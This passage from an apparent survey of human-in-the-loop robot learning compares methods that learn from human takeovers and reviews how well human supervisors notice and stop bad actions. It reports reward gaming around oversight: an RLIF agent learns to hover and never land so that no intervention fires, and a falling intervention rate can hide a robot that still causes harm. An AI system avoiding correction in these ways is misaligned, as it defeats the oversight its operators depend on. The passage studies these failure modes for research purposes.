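|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
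| Pick up and place an object | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object inside, close it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

Adding takeovers barely changed success, with 93 successes in 130 attempts against 95 without them. Adding the world model raised the total to 122. At the end of training on the drawer task, the intervention rate was 0.018 with the world model and 0.113 with takeovers but no world model. In a full 22.5-second attempt, a human would be in control for 0.4 seconds instead of 2.5.

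The world model also helps to train the Q-values, so the success table does not isolate the effect of takeover prediction. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the world model but set the weight on takeovers to zero on the LEGO and drawer tasks. The robot then needed human control for longer than with the full system, but for less time than without a world model. This supports the claim that predicting takeovers reduces the supervisor's work. It is weaker evidence that the prediction raised success, because the comparison measured only human control.

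The trials were also small, with one training run per method on each task, so a lucky run could account for part of a difference. The operator knew which method was running, which could have influenced the intervention rates despite the strict rule. The success tests avoided this bias because the pedal was off. WHIRL's advantage over the version with takeovers was statistically significant on the three picking tasks but not on the two drawer tasks. After a standard (Bonferroni) correction for five comparisons, only the pick-and-place result would remain significant.

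### Whether interventions belong in the reward

RLIF uses interventions as its only reward signal, while *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* argues that they should not be part of the reward. A takeover reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as the danger. Once takeovers are included in the reward, each Q-value update carries their effect back to earlier actions, which may make the policy too cautious.

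Suppose a short route would earn 9 and a longer one 8.5, but a nervous operator always takes over on the short route, even though the robot could have managed it. If a takeover carries a penalty of 1, the short route's value falls to 8, so the robot learns to take the long one. In WHIRL, the estimated value of the short route would stay at 9. A designer who discovers that the operator was too nervous can set the weight on takeovers to zero without correcting the Q-values.

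Even with this separation, the operator still influences the policy. WHIRL pushes the policy away from actions that preceded takeovers, so a nervous operator can make the robot overly cautious. The researchers acknowledge that a much more or less cautious operator might require recalibration. The predictor also looks only one step ahead, which is a twentieth of a second on their arm. A penalty in the reward can affect much earlier actions, so the robot can learn to avoid the situation in the first place.

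Wagener and colleagues give a formal argument for using a penalty. In their setting, the robot has a task reward and an intervention ends the episode. If the rule for intervening always leaves at least one action available, any negative penalty ensures that the best policy never triggers an intervention. The penalty can therefore be small, as it is in Res-HIL, provided that the rule identifies real danger. If a nervous operator also blocks safe actions, the same result means that the best policy will avoid those actions too.

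Whether to count interventions in the reward depends partly on what other information the robot has. WHIRL has a reward for success, so it can treat takeovers as advice. RLIF had no such reward in the cloth task, so removing interventions from the reward would have left it nothing to learn from. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* did not test a version of WHIRL with takeovers in the reward, so it argues against this design from reasoning rather than a direct comparison.

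### Avoiding interventions by doing nothing

RLIF's reward penalizes only interventions, so the highest possible return is 0. Every policy that avoids all interventions gets this return, whether or not it completes the task. Even a robot that never moves could get the maximum return if no one intervened.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* demonstrates the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to land. An artificial supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never land. The paper proves that RLIF ranks policies that avoid all interventions only by how random their behaviour is, favouring more randomness to encourage exploration.

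RLIF did much better when the supervisor intervened on any action that was clearly worse than the best one. Hovering forever is such an action, so the supervisor intervened. The theorem's assumption that the supervisor applies the same standard in every state therefore matters a great deal.

Human supervisors often intervene when nothing dangerous is happening, as the participants in *Q-OIL* did when progress stalled. *UniIntervene* also describes operators stepping in when the robot is unlikely to make progress. Under such a supervisor, a robot that stays still is penalized too. This probably helps explain why the robot trained with RLIF learned to insert the peg instead of holding it still, since the supervisor intervened whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly.

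But this answer depends on how long the supervisor waits before helping and on the instructions the supervisor follows. RLIF's attempts lasted at most five seconds, so a supervisor who waited six seconds would never have penalised a motionless arm. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) tells the operator not to intervene after a severe deviation, such as moving in a completely wrong direction, and to let the robot explore until time runs out. After five failed attempts in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task from the start. These instructions may help a robot with a task reward to explore, but under RLIF's reward they would leave some of the worst behaviour unpenalised.

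WHIRL's pedal rule does not allow the operator to intervene when progress stalls either, so a hand that stayed motionless inside its workspace would have an intervention rate of zero. WHIRL avoids this outcome because it also rewards success and starts from a policy that already attempts the task. Its success rates show that it did not reduce interventions by no longer attempting the task.

Designers can also discourage waiting or make it impossible. In their real-robot trials, Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward at every ordinary step, so 20 idle steps reduced the total reward as much as one intervention. Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward speed, so a parked car received no reward. The robot in *LaND* chose only its heading, so it could not avoid disengagements by standing still.

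When there is no task reward, the robot can instead stay close to an earlier policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* proposes a method for this, RIFT, which penalises both interventions and departures from the earlier policy. Among behaviours that avoid interventions, RIFT favours those that were likely under the earlier policy. If that policy fired the engine to land 50% of the time and hovered 5% of the time, RIFT would favour landing. In Lunar Lander, RIFT learned to land under the same supervisor whose interventions had led RLIF to stay in the air. It also performed better when interventions came late.

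RIFT needs an earlier policy that contains useful information about the task. A policy trained only to avoid interventions landed successfully almost half the time, but further training with RIFT hardly improved it. All of these tests used simulated supervisors, so they do not show how well RIFT would work with a person's less consistent interventions.

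## Trials that train a robot on the human's replacement actions

RLIF learned from when a supervisor stepped in. An override also supplies a replacement action, and most current systems for training real robots learn from that action too. Once the robot has executed the action, the learning algorithm can use it in three ways.

Imitation learning, as in HG-DAgger, trains the policy to output the human's replacement action in similar states. Reinforcement learning stores the action in the replay buffer and estimates its Q-value, so the policy moves towards the action only if the estimate is high. Preference learning pairs the human's action with the robot's rejected proposal and trains the policy to favour the human's.

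Suppose a robot holds a plug 5 millimetres to the right of its socket and proposes to move further right. The human moves it 2 millimetres left instead. A robot trained by imitation learns to move 2 millimetres left. A robot trained by reinforcement learning learns from the result of that move, and may find by itself that moving 5 millimetres left is quicker. A robot trained on preferences learns only that moving 2 millimetres left is better than moving right, which remains true even if the correction was clumsy. Some systems combine these methods. For example, Iavorskaia and colleagues penalise the steps before a takeover and also train the policy to copy the human's actions.

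### HIL-SERL

Most later trials build on HIL-SERL, a 2024 system that Luo and colleagues used to train robot arms to insert memory cards. An operator first steers the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes to train an image classifier, which gives the reward when it recognises success. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises by itself, and the operator takes over when necessary.

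Each training batch draws half its steps from the store of demonstrations and half from the replay buffer. Corrections go into both, so the algorithm trains on each correction far more often than on each step the policy took. If the demonstration store holds 2,000 steps and the replay buffer 20,000, the algorithm samples each correction 11 times as often.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with imitation on twelve tasks, with 100 test attempts per task. These are nine of them:

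| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 100% | 79% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 100% | 95% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 100% | 79% |
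| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 100% | 8% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 100% | 46% |

HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all twelve tasks, and only the timing belt task took more than 2.5 hours to train. Imitation learning averaged 49.7% success on the same tasks. For ten of them, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, which averaged 54.2% with as many episodes and about as many corrections as HIL-SERL. Live correction is impractical on the other two, the Jenga and pan tasks, so there the robot imitated only recorded demonstrations.

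The robots trained by reinforcement learning were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for those trained by imitation. Discounting favors finishing sooner, so reinforcement learning removes the human hesitations that imitation copies.

To test how much the live corrections mattered, the researchers trained the robot on three tasks without them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. When the robot trained with corrections, the intervention rate fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks for which they plotted it, and the takeovers became shorter.

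### Lower scores on other robots

Several groups have since run HIL-SERL on their own robots as a baseline for a new method, often with much worse results. SiLRI, the system in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, adjusts how closely the policy follows the human in each state. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats overrides as preferences. PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), corrects the credit that a robot's mistakes receive when a human rescues it. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) copies an action only if it has the higher estimated value. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful human experience to guide the value estimates.

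| New method | Tasks | HIL-SERL | New method's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | Close a bin, push a T-shaped block, hang a knot, pick up a spoon | 93, 27, 0, 47% | 100, 67, 100, 87% |
| OHP-RL | Press a bell, push a ball, move a sandbag | 98, 36, 16% | 100, 70, 68% |
| PACT | Press a handle, insert a block, pick, pick and place, assemble | 85, 73, 67, 55, 10% | 95, 90, 95, 70, 62.5% |
| Max-Q | Pick up and insert a USB plug | 100% after 5 hours | 99% after 30 minutes |
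| ReF-HIL | Push a T-shaped block, unscrew a cap, fit a gear, insert a plug, route a cable | 17, 2, 7, 0, 0% | 100, 100, 95, 92, 95% |

The drop was milder in *UniIntervene*, where HIL-SERL averaged 81% over five tasks.

The robot's freedom of movement explains part of the difference. In the SiLRI trials, objects could be up to 30 centimetres away along each axis and the gripper could rotate freely. The SiLRI researchers say earlier set-ups allowed less than 10 centimetres, so their robot had far more to explore. Training time also matters, since HIL-SERL reached 100% on Wang and Wang's USB task when given five hours, whereas Liu and colleagues' runs lasted 23 to 143 minutes. A low score after an hour may therefore reflect slow learning rather than a limit on what the method can learn. Each team was also comparing HIL-SERL with its own method, which it had more reason to tune.

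The ranking of imitation and reinforcement learning also varied between studies. HG-DAgger, an imitation method, beat HIL-SERL, which uses reinforcement learning, on all five ReF-HIL tasks, by 87% to 17% on the T-shaped block. It also won on three of the four SiLRI tasks and tied on the fourth. But its policies were brittle. When the researchers moved the bin during the task, HG-DAgger's success fell from 93% to 7%, and HIL-SERL's fell to 33%. Mo and colleagues reproduced the original order, with HIL-SERL ahead on all three tasks. The 2024 results show what a carefully prepared system can achieve in a small workspace, but a team with a new robot should not expect 100% success within two hours.

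### Why the human's actions are hard to learn from

A human supervisor usually takes over because the policy is about to do something the supervisor would not do. The supervisor's actions are therefore ones the policy rarely chooses, so the value estimates near them are based on little data.

HIL-SERL moves its value estimate for an executed action towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in the next state, not the one the human took there. Suppose the human rescues a jammed plug in two steps, lifting it clear and then inserting it for a reward of 10. After the lift, the current policy would let go of the plug, which the robot has never tried and the network estimates to be worth 2. Ignoring discounting, the lift then gets a value of 2, although it led to a reward of 10. If the network's estimate had been 15, the lift would have got a higher value than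 success. The algorithm can correct the estimate only after the robot has let go of the plug a few times.

Zhang and colleagues saw real robots return to bad states even after repeated corrections, which they attribute to overestimated Q-values. They give several causes for the overestimation, including the gap between human and policy actions and the large number of training updates for each new piece of data.

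A rescue can also pass a lot of credit back to the robot's earlier mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.98, a mistake 30 steps before the human completes the task receives 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the final reward. The HIL-SERL researchers warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these cause overestimation and unstable training.

Adding imitation to reinforcement learning gives the policy some protection from bad value estimates, but the two objectives can conflict. Suppose an action is a single number, the Q-value is highest at 0.8, and the human chose 0.4. A policy that minimises (a − 0.8)² + (a − 0.4)² settles on 0.6, which is neither the action with the highest Q-value nor the human's. The penalty for departing from the human's action helps early in training, when the Q-values are poor, but later keeps the policy from choosing better actions.

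SiLRI learns a separate weight for imitation in each state, raising it where the human's actions are consistent and lowering it where they vary. In the knot task, operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time but struggled to get it onto the hook. SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data. On the bin task, a version of SiLRI with a fixed weight learned as quickly as the full method at first but then got worse.

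### Preferences and the credit for a rescue

PACT tries to find the robot's mistakes and take back the credit they received. It first trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. After an episode that ended in a rescue, it looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress fell by more than 4.5 percentage points within four steps. It then lowers the robot's Q-value training targets for the steps from that point until progress recovered or the human took over.

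PACT bases the size of the correction on the critic's ratings at the moment of takeover. If the critic wrongly rates the robot's action at 0.7 and the human's at 0.5, PACT subtracts the full 0.2 difference from the critic's training target at the end of the faulty stretch and about 5% of it at the beginning, where the connection with the takeover is weaker. If the critic already rates the human's action higher, PACT doesn't change the targets, even if both ratings are far too high. A separate term trains the policy to move towards the human's action and away from the action the human rejected.

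Across the five tasks, PACT raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5% and lowered the intervention rate from 47.1% to 32.3%. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full system, 80% without the preference term, and 60% without the credit correction.

Liu and colleagues also compared the estimated Q-values in the faulty stretches with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were above the returns on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's were below them by 0.04 to 0.15, and the gap was larger than HIL-SERL's on four tasks. However, the returns include reward from the human's rescue. The robot would have earned less alone, so an estimate below the returns may be more accurate.

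OHP-RL leaves the Q-values as they are and applies the human's preference directly to the policy. A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each state pulls the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. In states where a human intervened, the gate's target depends on the Q-value of the human's action minus that of the policy's current choice. The target is 0.5 when the two Q-values are equal and falls as the policy's rises above the human's. In all other states, training pushes the gate towards zero.

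Replacing the learned gate with a constant 0.5 reduced success at pressing a bell from 100% to 76%, and removing reinforcement learning reduced it to 34%. On the hardest task, the sandbag, the preference method OHP-RL did almost no better than SiLRI, which uses adjustable imitation, succeeding 68% of the time compared with 66%.

### Selective imitation and the human action fence

Wang and Wang train their critic on the total reward that followed each short sequence of actions in the log, so it doesn't rely on guesses about what the policy would do next. In the plug example, the lift has a value of 10 because the human went on to insert the plug. The policy then compares its own action with one from the log and imitates the one with the higher value. When that is its own action, the policy stays roughly the same.

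This makes the other problem worse. As the ReF-HIL researchers point out, a logged return also credits the robot's mistakes with the success of a later rescue. Wang and Wang's speed-up is large, but it comes from one real task and two simulated ones. They list tests of the separate components as future work, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing between the two actions.

ReF-HIL learns a separate reference policy, with its own Q-values, from successful human experience. To preserve the value of successful human actions, training penalizes the main critic when it values the reference action below these Q-values, but not when its estimate is higher. The critic also learns to rank the robot's last actions before each intervention, up to ten of them, below the reference action, which lowers the value of the preceding mistakes.

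The second component, the "human action fence", marks out a region of actions close to what humans did in similar states. Inside the fence, the policy follows the Q-values with no penalty for departing from the human. Outside it, the system gives every action a lower value than the reference action, and the value falls with distance. This prevents the policy from selecting untried actions because their estimated values are inflated.

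ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes of training. On the cable task, final success was 95%, compared with 47% without the reference values and 77% without the fence. On the gear task, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100%. To test the conflict between imitation and value directly, the researchers added an imitation penalty inside the fence. After about 70 minutes on the cable task, this version succeeded 45% of the time and the standard one 90%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

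### Takeovers of mixed quality

Steering a humanoid is much harder than steering an arm. In *ROVE*, the supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. An operator in a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back at first, so *ROVE* separates this adjustment from the recovery that follows.

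Its value estimates also give more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. If half the recoveries from some state score −20 and half score −100, an ordinary estimate would be the average, −60. If errors count nine times as much when the outcome is better than the estimate, the estimate rises to −28, closer to what a competent recovery achieves. The system then labels as good the 30% of action sequences that improve most on these estimates and trains the policy to produce actions like them.

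Over three rounds of practice and correction, success at wiping a whiteboard rose from 9 to 16 of 20 attempts, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 17 to 26 of 30. HG-DAgger, which copied every human action, ended up performing worse than its starting policy on both tasks. But near danger, optimistic estimates reflect the best recoveries in the data, many of them made by a human, and the policy may not be able to repeat them.

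In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They found HIL-SERL's algorithm unstable on this model. Their system, Hi-ORS, uses no value estimates. It keeps only successful episodes, including those with human help, and trains the model to imitate them. The model learned to insert a thin bottle into its base with 80% success in 1.5 hours, compared with 0% without human corrections.

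### Stopping harm and speeding up learning

The two reasons these papers usually give for having a human in the loop are to prevent damage and to speed up learning. In HIL-SERL, the operator steps in when the robot is heading for a state it cannot recover from and also when it is merely stuck. The system stores both kinds of intervention the same way.

To prevent harm, the supervisor should step in early and every time, and any safe action will do. To speed up learning, the supervisor should instead let the robot make harmless mistakes and then give a correction that advances the task. The SiLRI paper reports that intervening over every minor error slowed training because the policy came to rely on help.

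Mo and colleagues measured part of this conflict in the sandbag task. Operators normally moved the arm back towards a good path. When they only moved it away from unsafe regions, the success rate fell from 66% to 30% for SiLRI and from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL. Corrections that only keep the robot safe are therefore worse training data, and a supervisor judged by the robot's progress has a reason to give fewer of them.

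Some of the learning rules also don't account for harm. Hi-ORS discards failed episodes, so the policy learns nothing from an accident that ended one. If the robot knocks against the table and then completes the task, the episode counts as a success, and the policy learns to copy the knock. ReF-HIL lets operators mark states as unrecoverable, but it values them as if the robot had used up the remaining time, so a plug that has rolled out of reach would have the same value as a cracked circuit board.

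### What the trials counted

| Trial | Performance measures | Damage, collisions or emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Success, task time, intervention rate | No count |
| Hi-ORS | Success, training time | No count |
| SiLRI | Success, episode length, intervention rate | No count |
| OHP-RL | Success, task time, episode length, intervention rate | No count |
| PACT | Success, training time, intervention rate | No count |
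| ROVE | Success | No count |
| Max-Q | Success, training time | No count |
| GAINS | Success, episode length, intervention rate | Safety violations, in simulation only |
| ReF-HIL | Success, episode length, intervention rate | No count |

The HIL-SERL paper reports that training left the delicate computer parts undamaged and that the assembled computer started up. This is reassuring, but less informative than a count of collisions over many hours of practice. A low-level controller also limited how hard the arm could push, so it may have done as much as the operator to prevent damage.

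GAINS counted an episode as a safety violation if the simulated robot left its workspace, moved too fast or hit itself. Success rate is a poor substitute for this count. In one test, when the researchers removed a component that helps the critic learn from successes, the success rate fell by 30.7%, but violations also fell because the robot had become overly cautious. A less cautious robot could presumably succeed more often and have more accidents.

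These trials therefore provide good evidence that human corrections speed up learning, but almost no evidence about how much harm the corrections prevent. To measure safety, a trial would have to count harmful events during training and compare that count with the count under another safeguard, such as an automatic limit on force. It would also need many episodes, because a robot that has no accidents in 300 episodes could still have a true accident rate of 1%.

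### What a falling intervention rate means

Six of the nine trials report an intervention rate, and the HIL-SERL researchers take a fall in this rate as a sign that the policy is improving. But the rate also depends on how often the supervisor responds when the robot is in trouble. Suppose the robot is in trouble during 40% of its steps and the supervisor takes control in 90% of those cases, which gives an intervention rate of 36%. The rate would fall to 9% if the robot improved until it was in trouble during only 10% of its steps, or if the robot stayed the same and the supervisor took control in only 22.5% of cases.

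The supervisor may become more tolerant, for example by growing used to the robot's habits, getting tired or following instructions. HIL-SERL instructs operators to intervene often at first and gradually less as the policy improves, so part of the decline in its intervention rate is built into the procedure. In simulation, GAINS limits the number of takeovers per episode, which caps the intervention rate however badly the robot behaves.

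The intervention rate also depends on the operator's skill. In the SiLRI trials, a skilled operator needed 99 steps to push the T-shaped block into place and an unskilled one needed 125. With the same policy and the same number of rescues, the unskilled operator would have produced a higher intervention rate.

Testing the robot without help removes much of this ambiguity. HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all their final test attempts, so they had clearly improved. The SiLRI researchers also count a training episode as a success only if nobody intervened. These tests still measure only whether the robot completes the task. If a supervisor has stopped reacting when the gripper scrapes the circuit board, the intervention rate falls and the robot passes its tests while still scraping the board.

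To check for this, researchers could show the supervisor recordings from early and late in training, in random order, and ask when they would step in. Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure to measure how consistently people time their interventions. If the supervisor would step in more often on the late recordings than they did during training, tolerance caused part of the fall.

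## How well people notice and stop bad actions

Researchers have also studied the supervisors themselves, including when they step in, how quickly they react and how long they stay alert.

### Missed harms and needless stops

A supervisor can let a harmful action run or stop a harmless one. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, describe the trade-off between these errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Dangerous movements usually look more alarming than safe ones, but the two overlap, so the supervisor has to choose how alarming a movement must look before they press stop, just as the designers of the Atari blocker had to choose its threshold. To reduce both errors at once, the supervisor needs a clearer view of the robot or more skill at reading its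 movements.

The best threshold depends on how common danger is and on what each error costs. In the standard form of the theory, an ideal observer presses stop when what they see is more than β times as likely under a dangerous movement as under a safe one, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless stop)/(cost of a missed harm)

and p is the share of movements that are dangerous. Suppose a missed harm costs 50 times as much as a needless stop. If one movement in 100 is dangerous, β is about 2. If the robot improves until only one in 1,000 is dangerous, β rises to about 20, so the observer waits for much stronger evidence. With normally distributed evidence and average levels of alarm three standard deviations apart, the observer misses about 10% of dangerous movements in the first case and 31% in the second. The number of missed harms still falls, but only by a factor of about three, although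 danger has become ten times rarer.

People tend to choose less extreme thresholds than this ideal, so they would probably stop the safer robot somewhat more readily. But Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can push the threshold too high. A research team that judges its supervisor by how fast the robot learns may create the same pressure.

### What makes people step in

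The eight people in the *Q-OIL* study supervised 24 training runs of a simulated arm, about 200,000 recorded steps in all. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its Q-values to judge each of the robot's and the human's actions.

People took over when the robot's recent progress stalled or reversed, measured as the change in the best obtainable return over the last few steps. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. For example, a robot that nudges a block against the rim of a bin for several seconds may never make one conspicuously bad move, but its supervisor will eventually lose patience and take over.

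In held-out test data, a simple model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. Only 17.5% of the better model's predicted interventions matched real ones, so much of the timing remains unexplained.

This finding also affects how much to trust trials with simulated supervisors. RLIF's simulated supervisor, for example, compared single actions. When four real people supervised training on two simulated tasks, both RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

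The human's replacement actions were often poor, beating the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. On average, a corrective action implied a route to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. Corrections may be poor partly because people find it harder to take over partway through a failing attempt than to start a task from the beginning.

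These figures measure the quality of overrides, not how often people were wrong to stop the robot, which is what matters for a veto. If the supervisor lifts the arm away from the rim in the wrong direction, the correction may score below the robot's own nudge, even though stopping the robot was sensible because it would have kept nudging. The scoring also favours the robot, because a Q-value from the reference policy assumes near-perfect actions afterwards, which a stuck robot would not have taken. The study did not test whether people notice danger, since participants intervened when the robot was failing or making slow progress.

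Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a supervisor who looks ahead to harm. In their model, the probability that the supervisor presses stop in state s, while the robot follows policy π, is

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α · E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + ...])

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the danger of the current and later steps, and E is the average over what the robot might do. The numbers α and γ describe the supervisor's caution, and this γ can differ from the discount factor in the robot's reward. Suppose the robot is heading for a single hazard with a danger of 1, and α = 1. A supervisor with γ = 0.8 has a 28% chance of pressing stop when the hazard is five steps away and a 1% chance when it is 20 steps away. With γ = 0.98, the chance at 20 steps is 49%.

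The robot then infers the hazards from the stops. It describes each situation by a list of features and assumes that danger is a weighted sum of them. It uses Bayesian inference to look for weights that make both the recorded stops and the absence of stops elsewhere likely. Each record includes the policy that was running, because the supervisor was reacting to where the robot was going as well as where it was. The robot subtracts the estimated danger from its reward and trains again.

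In a simulated world with one goal and five hazards, 100 rounds of feedback produced an agent that earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the teacher was a program that followed the same formula the learner assumed, which makes inference much easier than with a person.

Poletti and colleagues also showed 100 volunteers nine videos of an agent moving among the hazards and asked whether they would stop it, and when. For four of the videos, they compared the answers with the formula's predictions. In three, the typical stopping time was close to the prediction for at least one of several values of γ. This is a lenient test, because a different γ could fit each video. The volunteers were also choosing a moment in a recording, so their answers show when people think they should stop a robot, not whether they would manage to do so in real time.

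Experience also affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels, and sent it a new waypoint when it ran into difficulty. Everyone saw the same recorded run up to the moment they intervened. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Waiting is useful when a robot is only stuck, but it could be harmful when the robot faces a real hazard. The study included no such hazards, and only five of its participants were experienced.

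### Stricter with the better robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on a real robot arm. Sixty people each watched the arm try to place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it by hand towards the right hole. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the rest. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but its movements were fixed in advance.

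| | Weak robot (25% success) | Strong robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the strong robot and overlook its mistakes. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. Effort may also explain part of the result, since the weak robot needed three times as many corrections and people had to push the arm for each one. The result also conflicts with the ideal-observer calculation, in which frequent failures should make a supervisor quicker to stop the robot.

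The supervisors' changing standard is a second source of distortion in the intervention rate. Between the weak robot and the strong one, failures fell by two thirds, from 48 in 64 trials to 16. At the error rates in the table, the number of trials with a correction would fall by only about half, from 43 to 20. In this case, the changing standard would hide some of the robot's improvement instead of exaggerating it.

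The team also varied how the arm moved. A "legible" movement exaggerates its direction early so that an observer can guess the target sooner, while an illegible one starts towards the wrong targets. Movement style made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, but with only ten people in each combination of skill and movement style, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The more informative eye display in *Mirror Eyes* did lead people to say "stop" sooner.

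Even the strong robot failed in a quarter of its trials, so its supervisors saw a mistake at least every few minutes. The study cannot show what happens when a robot fails only once a day.

### Reaction time and the distance to a hazard

A supervisor who notices a danger still has to decide, move a hand and wait for the robot to brake. If the robot moves at speed v, the person takes t seconds to respond and the brakes slow the robot at rate a, it travels

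d = vt + v²/2a

before it stops. At 1 metre per second, a response of 0.8 seconds uses up 0.8 metres before braking starts. Braking at 5 metres per second squared adds another 0.1 metres, so the veto has to begin at least 90 centimetres from the hazard. At that distance, a movement that will end in a collision may look much like an ordinary reach, and a supervisor who waits to be sure will be too late. Faster robots therefore force the supervisor to accept more needless stops.

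How quickly people react depends heavily on what they expect. Helander and colleagues asked nine men to press a button whenever a robot arm went past its usual stopping point. The men took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds at 45, because the faster overrun was easier to see. Tripling the speed therefore less than doubled the overrun, from 6 to 10.9 centimetres. But these men were expecting overruns and had nothing else to do.

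Helander and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which the arm moved towards the person instead of rising as commanded. People took an average of 0.53 seconds to respond. A safety limit must also protect people when they respond slowly, and adding two standard deviations to the average to allow for this gives 1.42 seconds.

| Speed of the robot | Stops after a 0.4 s response | After 0.8 s | After 1.42 s |
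|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 11 cm | 21 cm | 36 cm |
| 1 m/s | 50 cm | 90 cm | 152 cm |
| 2 m/s | 120 cm | 200 cm | 324 cm |

The table assumes the same braking rate as the example. Its slowest speed is the limit that American and international standards of the 1980s set for a robot arm with a person working beside it. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, recommended a stricter limit of 17 centimetres per second after tests with nine people. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when they had a more demanding task to do at the same time, when the light was very dim, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision.

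A better stop button speeds up human intervention only slightly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed how long people took to move a hand to the stop button on a robot's handheld controller. The averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, depending on the button's size and position. The rest of the delay is the time people take to notice a problem and decide to stop the robot, which varies far more. In *Mirror Eyes*, with the less informative display, one participant said "stop" 2.5 seconds into the robot's routine, while another took 12.7 seconds to react to the same kind of mistake.

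### Long stretches in which nothing happens

Supervising a well-trained robot is less like a reaction-time experiment, which lasts minutes and contains plenty of events, than like watching a radar screen, the task that led the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study sustained attention in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road* summarises later research showing that people become less likely to detect a rare target as time passes. Most of the decline happens within the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when targets are rare and the task demands little.

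The effect is sometimes small. *Mind the road* compared manual and partly automated driving in a simulator and found no overall change over time in how quickly people responded to hazards. Their responses did slow slightly under automation, but stayed about the same in manual driving.

An obvious failure can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Some tasks contained a defect that produced no error message. Participants found and fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the work was quite unlike watching a robot. Participants often felt confident after missing a defect, which suggests that feeling alert is a poor guide to whether a supervisor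 is catching errors.

### The Tempe crash

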